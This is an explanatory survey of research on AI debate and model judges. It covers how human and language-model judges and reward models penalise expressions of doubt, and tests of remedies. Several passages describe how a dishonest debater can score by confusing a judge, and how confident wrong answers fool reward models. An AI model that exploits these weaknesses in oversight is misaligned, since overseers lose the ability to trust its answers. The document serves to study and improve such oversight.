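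An admission in a debate comes with reasons, and these might matter more to a judge than the doubt alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant saw an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. People were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the system was more certain, averaging about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 when it was less certain. The explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system. This is mildly discouraging for the 2018 rule, which needs judges to respond to the reasons for ignorance, though these participants had no opponent to tell them when an explanation was weak.

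### Language models that grade answers

Model judges can penalise doubt even when they are given the correct answer for reference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test with 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers added expressions of certainty ("I am confident") or doubt ("I'm not sure") to each answer without meaning to change its content. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the altered answer, and had to mark the altered answer as correct or incorrect.

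When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of them in their plain form but only 73.7% when phrases expressing doubt were added. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. It fell by only three percentage points for Llama 3 70B, and by about three for GPT-4 Turbo on each of two sets of questions. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because about a tenth of the added phrases were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a judge could fairly question whether a sentence that begins this way contains an answer.

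Nine people did the same task on 100 of the answers, with three people judging each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt. The test was small, but the result fits the research on witnesses. People use confidence as a clue when they lack better evidence, and these judges had the reference answer.

A debate judge has to compare two sides without a reference answer. In a second test, the judges did the same, choosing between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain and 88.3% when only the right one expressed doubt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Doubt can also reverse a judge's preference between two models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the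 time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's responses.

These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, but newer systems have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which give answers the numerical scores that developers use in training. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a right answer with doubt, then a wrong answer with doubt, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reversed the last two, scoring wrong answers higher when they were introduced with "The answer is" than with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the right answer expressed doubt and the wrong one did not, the models' accuracy at picking the right one fell by 22.6% on average.

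This bias probably comes partly from the human raters whose preferences reward models learn from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that these raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. It also cites a finding that reward models score the same response higher when someone appends a higher confidence figure to it.

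Model judges also mark down answers for cautious phrasing that expresses no real doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models grade job interviews on a five-point scale. Answers with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems" averaged 2.61, compared with 3.28 for answers with the same content but no such phrases.

All these tests concern answers that express doubt, so they offer little evidence about how a judge would treat a debater that gives no answer and argues that nobody could give one.

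### Judges in debates

Michael and colleagues describe the best-known experiment with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of around 6,000 words, which they could not read. Two debaters who had read the story defended opposing answers, one right and one wrong, and could quote short passages. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half of the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

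After each round, judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1.

| Who argued | Format | Judges' accuracy | Judges' average score | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | −0.89 | 11 points |
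| People | Single adviser | 74% | −1.24 | 17 points |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | −1.20 | 16 points |
| GPT-4 | Single adviser | 80% | −1.16 | 17 points |

Only in debates between people did the average judge score better than one who declared total ignorance at once. In the other settings, judges were right at least 74% of the time but lost points by continuing too long and being too sure. A judge who says 99% and is wrong scores −6.6, which cancels the advantage of more than five right verdicts at the same confidence. Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

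Michael and colleagues expect that some questions will produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, however well both sides argue. They hope that a judge who can report low confidence will at least avoid being confidently wrong. If judges are well calibrated, debate is still useful for the questions it can settle and does little harm on the rest. As a last resort, judges could rule for a debater only when it has proved its case, and no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute an argument as evidence for it. This would lose some of the original method's power, but it would also avoid some of the trouble with obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories.

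A judge who stays at 50% gives neither side a clear win and gives no credit to a debater who said that the question could not be settled. Staying at 50% may even help a dishonest debater. In the experiment, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer. A debater defending a false answer therefore gained more by confusing a judge who was close to the truth than by winning over an undecided one. Moving the judge from 10% to 50% on the false answer added 2.3 points, while moving the judge from 50% to 90% added only 0.85.

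Newer experiments test judges who start with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates about COVID-19 judged by people and language models with differing beliefs about it. After the debates, the people were right 70.1% of the time, while the models, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people who also had prior beliefs, half of which were false, and found that debate made the people more accurate. For AI judges without assigned beliefs, the effect depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

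A judge with a single adviser may do worse when that adviser is more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which model judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

None of these experiments let a debater argue that the question could not be settled. Assigning each debater an answer guarantees that one side is right and makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure, but it also means the judge can treat a debater's doubt as a clue that the debater has the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which debaters could choose which answer to defend but could not reject both. The experiments therefore don't show how often judges would accept a justified admission of ignorance or recognize a false one.

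### Making judges fairer to doubt

The easiest remedy is to tell judges how to treat doubt. In the tests with reference answers, the researchers warned judges that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving" and, separately, asked them to reason before giving a verdict. Both methods reduced the bias, but neither removed it. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways of reducing bias in their interviews. The gap shrank overall, but some models kept their bias or became more biased.

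Instructions to a judge can also set the score for an admission of ignorance. One grading prompt, printed in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), tells the judge to give 1 point out of 5 to an entirely wrong answer stated confidently, 2 to one that expresses doubt, and 3 to "I don't know". If a confident right answer earns the full 5, a model trying to maximize its average score should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. But the judge must know which answers are right to apply this scale, and every "I don't know" gets the same score, whether or not the ignorance is justified.

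Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the reward models. They took the difference between each model's average internal activations for answers with doubt and for the same answers without it. They removed this component from the activations before the model computed a score. Afterwards, the models tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and doubtful wording higher where they had not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

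A related correction for stated confidence worked less consistently. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preferences had been fairly sensible before. A weaker correction avoided the loss. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so it is unclear whether such training would teach it to admit more doubt.

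Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Panels of AI judges gained much less. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy started low because Carro and colleagues had given about half of these judges false beliefs. Discussion mostly made judges conform. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, they gave up right answers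 less often than wrong ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

AI judges on a panel tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges were correlated at 0.94 or higher, and those of MiniMax judges at about 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging seven judges is about as reliable as averaging 1.3 independent ones. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent. If every judge on a panel marks down expressions of doubt, adding more such judges will not help a debater that admits ignorance.

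Developers could also select or train better judges. The best two judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, although picking them out afterwards probably overstates their skill. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had convinced them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases, and they recommend training judges in calibration. They tested neither remedy, but they did tell judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. Judges could not get this feedback on questions that nobody can answer.

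Developers can ask judges how sure they are and ignore the verdicts of those who are unsure. Carro and colleagues tested this on people's judgments after a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the judgments were right. Those given with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the total. Out of every 1,000 judgments, keeping only these would remove about 318 wrong ones and 406 right ones. The filter is therefore worth using if the harm from rewarding a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the good from rewarding a right one. The removed judgments were right only 56% of the time, so most of these judges had good reason to be unsure.
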